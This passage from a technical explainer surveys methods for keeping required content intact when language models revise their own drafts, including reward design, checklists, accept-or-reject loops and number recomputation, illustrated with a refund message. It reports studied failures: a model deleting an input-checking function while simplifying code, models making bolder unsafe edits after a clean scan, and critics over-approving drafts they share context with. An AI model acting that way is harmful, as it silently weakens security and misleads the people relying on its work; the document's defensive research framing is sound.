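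The results don't fully support the claim that DASH helps most where drift is common. Drift was reportedly most frequent on the 2025 AIME competition problems, but DASH lowered Dr. GRPO's accuracy there from 50.3% to 47.5%. Removing partial credit cut the average with GRPO from 57.5% to 54.6%, below the untrained model's 55.65%. With DASH, the traces stayed about the same length as with Dr. GRPO, but the model abandoned its approach 41% less often. DASH requires known answers and candidates that a program can recognise, which rules out most writing tasks.

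### What the reward must contain

To learn when to keep a draft, a model needs practice on both good and bad drafts, and a reward that compares each rewrite with the draft it replaced. *PAG* (2025), like SCoRe, rewards changes from wrong to right and penalises the reverse. *ManimCode* (2026) trains a model to revise programs that draw educational animations. A near copy of a working program earns 0, and a revision that no longer runs earns −1. For other revisions, a judge compares the old and new versions in both orders, so that the order affects its preference less.

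The size of the penalty determines how cautious the model becomes. Suppose that repairing a wrong draft earns 1 and breaking a right one costs 1 + λ. Changing the draft is then worthwhile only if

chance of repairing it > (1 + λ) × chance of breaking it

SCoRe in effect sets λ to 0. With α = 2, a right second answer scores three points more than a wrong one, whatever the first answer was. This suits a maths test, where every problem counts equally. An agent working on accounts that people already rely on should probably be trained with a higher λ, because breaking them may do more harm than leaving a fault in place. But if λ is too high, the model will stop making repairs.

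The reward should also be based on the version the system returns. *Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to speed up programs for graphics processors, treats the best version in a sequence as a more natural basis for reward than the last, because a later attempt can break a working program. This makes sense if the system can test every version and keep the best. If the system always returns the last version, rewarding the best would not penalize later revisions that make the program worse.

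For maths, checking the final answer covers most of what matters. For a message such as the one about the faulty heater, the reward r should be 1 only if every required item is correct. If the reward adds points for each item to points for warmth and brevity, a model can make up for dropping the order number by sounding friendlier. The rewriting stage of Constitutional AI had a similar gap, because its principles covered harm but not whether a reply kept its useful information.

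## Ways to keep the original requirements through revision

Most people who run a revision loop cannot retrain the model, but they can decide what goes into its prompts and which drafts the program accepts. Researchers have carefully measured how well some safeguards based on these choices work, but have hardly measured others.

### Listing the required items

The simplest safeguard is to list the required items before the first rewrite and have a program check for each one after every rewrite. This catches omissions that a critic misses because the text still reads well. For the refund message, the list has four entries and the check takes a few lines of code. The entries should come from the request or the shop's records, because a list taken from the draft would repeat its mistakes and omissions.

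A program can check only some requirements. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a request for exactly ten funny poems. Code can count the poems, but a model has to judge whether they are funny. *ContextCov* (2026) uses a model to turn the instruction files that developers write for coding agents into Python checks. The model does this once, and the checks then run without it. The model can misread an instruction when it writes a check, so someone should review the checks.

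*WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) uses such lists in a system that generates months of workplace email for testing question-answering agents. Each task in a simulated project names the files it must produce, and a program checks that every file a later task needs is on an earlier task's list. The system also sets the correct answers to the test questions before a model writes the emails, so the emails may add details but must not change an answer. The paper does not test how much these measures contribute. The best evidence for program checks is still the length task, which the strongest models nearly always completed when a program gave them feedback.

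### Giving the model the original task

A critic that receives only the latest draft cannot detect that a revision has removed an order number. Including the original request and the list of requirements in the critic's prompt fixes this, but makes the prompt longer in every round. In the experiment by Yen and colleagues, critiques helped fix twice as many failed criteria when the critic could see the criteria.

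The model that revises a text may also need the original task and its context. *Aegix Pulse* tested this on 48 invented social-media posts, each with a request for a small change. The model revised each post once with only the post and the request, and once with the original task, the brand's profile and the context used to write the post as well. With the extra information, a judge model's average score for preserving the original rose from 4.46 to 4.75 out of 5, but after correction for multiple comparisons the difference could be due to chance. Both versions got a perfect score for keeping facts, so the test could not show whether the extra information helps protect them.

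In *Beyond Output Critique* (February 2026), Rahmani and colleagues proposed *Self-Thought*, a method that replaces the critique with a restatement of the task. The model first fills in a structured template with the given values, the constraints, the type of problem and, where relevant, the answer format. It then writes a new answer from the task, the old answer and the completed template. The table shows one round with GPT-4o mini on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The model's first answers were right 38.8% of the time. The repair and harm rates are calculated from the published results.

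| Method | Right after one round | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 25.5% | 18% | 63% |
| Reflexion | 26.5% | 15% | 55% |
| Checklist written by the model | 38.8% | 30% | 47% |
| Self-Thought | 87.8% | 83% | 5% |

Across five sets of puzzles and maths problems, Self-Thought raised GPT-4o mini's average accuracy from 30% to 54%. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoner, improved only from 69% to 72%. The checklist method, in which the model writes yes-or-no questions and checks its own answer against them, lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 45%. How much a list of requirements helps therefore depends on how accurately the model checks its answer against it.

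Part of Self-Thought's gain may come from solving the problem again with a better plan. Using the template prompt to answer directly did worse than the full method, but that comparison used two sets of only 30 problems. None of the tasks required the model to carry details over from a draft, so the results do not show that restating the task would preserve a detail such as an order number during revision.

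### Changing only what needs to change

A model that edits only one sentence cannot damage the others. In one example from *When Models Edit Too Much*, a bug could be fixed by changing a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which made no difference to the test results. The simplest way to encourage smaller edits is to ask for them. Across 50 combinations of models and settings, adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request cut the average change beyond the minimal repair from 19.5% of the code to 13.1%, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose by 2.3 percentage points.

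Training can also limit what a model changes during revision. *PAFT* (2026) trains models to copy correct code by default and focus their edits on the faulty code. These models fixed more bugs on the first attempt than models given ordinary training on the same task.

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, published August 2026) describes a method for prose that changes only the words it flags. One model extracts up to ten factual claims from a summary. The program gathers evidence on each claim from the source article, Wikipedia and a web search, and two other models rate how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If the average rating is above 0.5, the first model is told to insert a correction and leave every other word alone. The process can repeat up to three times.

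Xie and Ni tested the method on 100 news summaries, of which 43 were correct and 57 contained a small planted error. It left every correct summary unchanged, but it also left most of the errors in place, and the flawed summaries' average factuality score rose only from 67 to 69 out of 100. When Llama 3.3 70B did the extracting and rewriting, the method made no edits. Each summary took about a minute.

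Three people rated the factual reliability of 50 summaries before and after correction, and the average rating rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5, a surprisingly large gain from so few edits. The paper also compares its overall factuality score of 82 with 60 for an earlier method, but it took the 60 from another publication, and the unedited summaries scored 81. The results show that a cautious editor can avoid harm, but it is much harder to do so while also making repairs.

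### The accept-or-reject loop

Lists and careful instructions still leave the model free to drop something. A program can prevent a loss from reaching the next round by accepting a rewrite only if every check that passed before still passes:

```
checks = checks written from the request
draft  = first draft
note   = empty
repeat at most N times:
    critique = critic(request, checks, draft)
    if draft passes all checks and critique is empty: stop
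    new  = rewrite(request, checks, draft, critique, note)
    lost = checks that draft passes and new fails
    if lost is empty:
        draft = new
        note  = empty
    else:
        note = "Rejected. Restore: " + lost
return draft
```

In the refund example, the first draft passes all four checks. The first rewrite apologises and thanks Ms Okafor but omits the order number, so the program rejects it and keeps the curt draft. The note tells the model to restore "70316", and it tries again:

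> Dear Ms Okafor, we're so sorry that your heater arrived faulty, and thank you for letting us know. Please mark the parcel "order 70316", send it to Unit 6, 40 Mill Road, Norwich, by 14 March, and we'll refund your £84.50.

This version passes. If the next rewrite changed the address to "our Norwich returns centre" and the deadline to "in the next two weeks", the program would reject it because both required items had been lost. The final message might be longer than the critic recommended, but Ms Okafor could act on it.

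If C(y) is the set of checks that a draft y passes, the program accepts a new draft y′ only when

C(y) ⊆ C(y′)

Checks can be added to the set but never removed, so the final draft passes every check that the first draft passed. This avoids the weakness of the audit in *CHASE*, which could not detect earlier losses.

A loop that rejects any rewrite missing a requirement may need extra attempts. With ten requirements and a 95% chance of keeping each one, a rewrite keeps all ten about 60% of the time, so the loop needs about 1.7 attempts per accepted rewrite if the attempts are independent. At 99%, it needs about 1.1. Models often repeat a failed draft, so the real number may be higher, and the loop needs a limit on attempts.

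### Protecting security code

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, tested a loop of this kind on code. They had models revise 24 short programs over ten rounds, in response to requests such as to add features or make the program faster. Before each change, their system lists the parts of the code that protect it, such as functions that check user input. It accepts a change only if the program's tests pass, a security scanner finds no new problem, the change stays within a size limit, and the most important listed parts remain. Otherwise the model tries again, and after too many failures the system keeps the old version.

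Claude Opus 4.5, which took no part in the loop, reviewed the code before and after it. The table shows the share of GPT-5-nano runs that ended with more security weaknesses of the kind scanners tend to miss.

| Protection | Runs that ended with more weaknesses |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Security scanner only | 20.8% |
| Tests only | 22.9% |
| Scanner and tests | 12.5% |
| Full system | 2.1% |

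In one case, a model asked to simplify a program deleted the function that checked user input. The scanner had no rule against this, but the full system rejected the change because the function was on its list.

Chen, Bian and colleagues suggest that the scanner increased these weaknesses because the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and made bolder changes. The increase could also be chance, since it amounts to only eight runs if each method had 96, as other figures in the paper suggest. Either way, the scanner alone gave no sign of reducing the weaknesses.

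The full system completed 77% of the requested changes, compared with 100% without protection. It would have completed 66% if it had not passed lessons from rejected attempts to the model. Those lessons raised the share of successful retries from 23% to 53%, so the system should always tell the model why it rejected an attempt.

### What the checks miss

A check for exact text can pass a message whose meaning has changed. Suppose a model changes "by 14 March" to "after 14 March" in a request for Ms Okafor to send the heater. The date and the other three items are still there, but the instruction is now wrong. A stricter check could look for the phrase "by 14 March", but it would also reject "no later than 14 March", which is correct. A model can compare the meanings, but Kaliutau's audit found that models often approve fluent rewrites that change the meaning.

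A checklist protects only the requirements on it. The first draft told Ms Okafor to write the order number on the parcel, but the list included only the number, not the instruction to write it there. A rewrite could begin "Thank you for contacting us about order 70316" and drop the instruction. It would pass all four checks, but the parcel would arrive without the order number on it.

More rounds of revision do not help with requirements that the feedback does not cover. In *GraphInstruct* (2026), models generated networks to a specification and revised them using a program's feedback. The gains levelled off after about five rounds. A measure of meaning that the program did not check stayed between 0.750 and 0.754 throughout, because the networks already passed the program's checks.

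### Recomputing numbers after each edit

Some facts are better checked against their source than against a fixed piece of text. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, November 2026) does this for research papers that an agent writes from experimental data. The agent leaves an invisible tag beside each number it adds or changes, pointing to a short Python function that calculates the number from the raw data. The checking program runs that function after the edit.

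A number passes if the value its function calculates rounds to the printed one, the function reads data files that have not changed since the session began, and the function neither contains the printed number nor does its own rounding. In the paper's example, the text gives an accuracy of 84.8%, but the function calculates 81.8421 from the data. The agent receives the calculated value with an instruction to confirm that the function calculates what the sentence claims, and then to correct the text.

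Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers, usually six in each. Most of the errors made the paper's own method look better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each paper in response to a review. The versions of the experiment differed only in when and how a check ran.

| Check | Planted errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Available if the agent chose to run it | 2.96 | 6.6 |
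| No check, but random refusals of edits | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 at the end | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| Automatic, with feedback after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic, with bad edits blocked | 0 | 19.9 |
| Program fills in the number | 0 | 7.8 |

All three automatic versions removed every planted error. Offering the agent the same check as an option had almost no effect, although this depended on the model. With the optional check, Claude Opus 5.5 left no errors and Claude Haiku 5.5 left 0.83 per paper.

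Feedback did as well as blocking because both gave the agent the correct value when it could fix the number in one edit. Random refusals removed few errors, so refusal alone does not explain the improvement. Blocking took more than twice as many turns because the agent had to redo each refused edit. Even when the prompt told the agent not to weaken the paper's main results, it corrected every flattering error after feedback. Blocking may still matter for a model whose training gave it a stronger reason to keep a result, or for irreversible actions, as with the gate in CAVE-Bench.

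The planted errors were a favourable case, since each affected number already had a working function. In a separate sample of numbers that agents had written themselves, the check caught 14 of the 16 errors that people found. The two it missed had functions that calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. One counted 14 data series where only 12 were distinct. The check also flagged 24 of 193 correct numbers, though some of these had missing tags or other faults that an agent could fix easily.

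The check took under a second for most papers and 80 seconds for the slowest. It had a larger effect on the writing, since agents that had to justify each number added 10 to 13 new numbers per paper, compared with 31 without the rule. Nguyen and Bagci consider this reduction worthwhile for a results section, but a reader who wanted the extra analyses might disagree.

### Which draft to return

Keeping every draft takes almost no extra resources and lets a loop return an earlier draft if the final round makes the output worse. In *GIER*, the share of relevant evidence that a model found for scientific claims rose by 8.3%, 5.4% and 1.7% in the first three rounds, barely changed in the fourth and fell by 0.9% in the fifth. The smallest model in *From Harm to Help* (2025) did best on competition maths after one round and then got worse. In both cases, returning the last draft would have lost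 some of the earlier gains.

Choosing the best draft requires a score that reflects what matters. In another part of the *PaperAnchor* study, Nguyen and Bagci planted five wrong numbers in each of 60 papers. More than nine in ten model-written reviews quoted at least one of these numbers, yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the three reviewing models, the drop was smaller than the typical difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper. Reviewers that saw the original and altered papers side by side preferred the original 88% to 94% of the time.

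A program should discard drafts that fail a required check before it uses any score. A judge can then compare the remaining drafts in pairs, once in each order.

### When to stop

If a program can check everything that matters, the loop should stop as soon as the output passes, because further rewrites could only do harm. *WINSYN* works this way, using a fixed program to judge the output and limiting the number of rounds. This rule would not work for the refund message, because the loop would stop at the curt first draft, which passes all four checks. Improving the tone requires at least one more rewrite, with the checks used to make sure the details stay correct.

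A model critic is less reliable at deciding when to stop revising. *ATLAS* (2026) found that the critic in a Self-Refine loop accepted the first draft on most questions, so the loop ended without any revision. For one comparison, *ATLAS* instructed the critic to reject every draft until there were at least three. Such an instruction encourages revision whether or not the first draft needs it, though a critic may not always comply.

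*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) treats the decision to stop revising as a balance between quality and cost. With three models, each round added less quality than the one before, while the cost rose steadily. Under those conditions, the best policy uses the same threshold in every round. This policy consistently did better than a fixed number of rounds, but a poor quality score would make the threshold unreliable.

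### A separate critic

A critic that shares the writer's context may also share its mistakes. In the essay experiment, scores were inflated when the author and judge saw the same history. *PaperAnchor* describes an early audit in which the auditing model could read the functions that the writing agent had left beside its numbers. When models repeated the audit without those functions, they disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors the first auditor had reported. In about ten of those 17, the first auditor had relied on a function that calculated the wrong quantity.

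A separate critic should therefore get the request, the requirements and the source data, but not the writer's explanation of its work. The Opus audit at the end of the *PaperAnchor* sessions worked this way and led the agent to correct 135 of the 138 planted errors. It also led the agent to change 14 numbers that the original calculations supported, though 13 of these changes came from one disagreement about which models to count. The audit took about 19 turns per paper on top of the writer's own, so it makes more sense as an occasional check on meaning than as part of every round.

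### When preservation gets in the way

A rule that protects good content can also protect a mistake. If the refund message's first draft had said £48.50 and the list had copied that figure, the program would reject any attempt to correct it. Checking the figure against the shop's records, as *PaperAnchor* checks against raw data, avoids this because only the right number passes. When a requirement needs to change, the change should come from the person who set it or from new evidence. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* lets the model propose a replacement for a protected part of the code, but approves it only if it gives the same protection.

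Small edits can also prevent a useful rewrite. *Reviser* (2026) trained small models to move a cursor and edit a text instead of writing it out again. On a task of making wording more neutral, the editing models scored 66.5 and 68.7, while comparable rewriting models scored 49.0 and 57.2. But copying the input unchanged scored 69.1, so much of the advantage came from changing less of the text. When asked to paraphrase, the editing model left most texts nearly unchanged.

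Changing a few words won't fix a report whose argument is in the wrong order. It is better to let the model rewrite the report freely, then check that the required facts are still there. The accept-or-reject rule can still be too strict if two requirements conflict, because it would reject a rewrite that repaired three items and lost one. Someone then has to decide which requirement matters more.

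| Task | Suitable safeguards | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with names, dates and amounts | List of required items, accept-or-reject loop | Changed meanings and unlisted instructions |
| Repairs to working code | Small edits, tests that must keep passing | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Reports based on data | Recalculation after each edit, occasional separate audit | A correct calculation of the wrong quantity |
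| Factual corrections to a sound text | Edits to flagged passages only | Errors that nothing flags |
| Essays and other open-ended writing | Few rounds, all drafts kept, side-by-side comparison | A judge with the same tastes as the writer |
| Puzzles and mathematics | Restated task, program check of the answer | A misread task |
| An agent's stored lessons | Separate entries instead of full rewrites | Bad advice that stays in the list |
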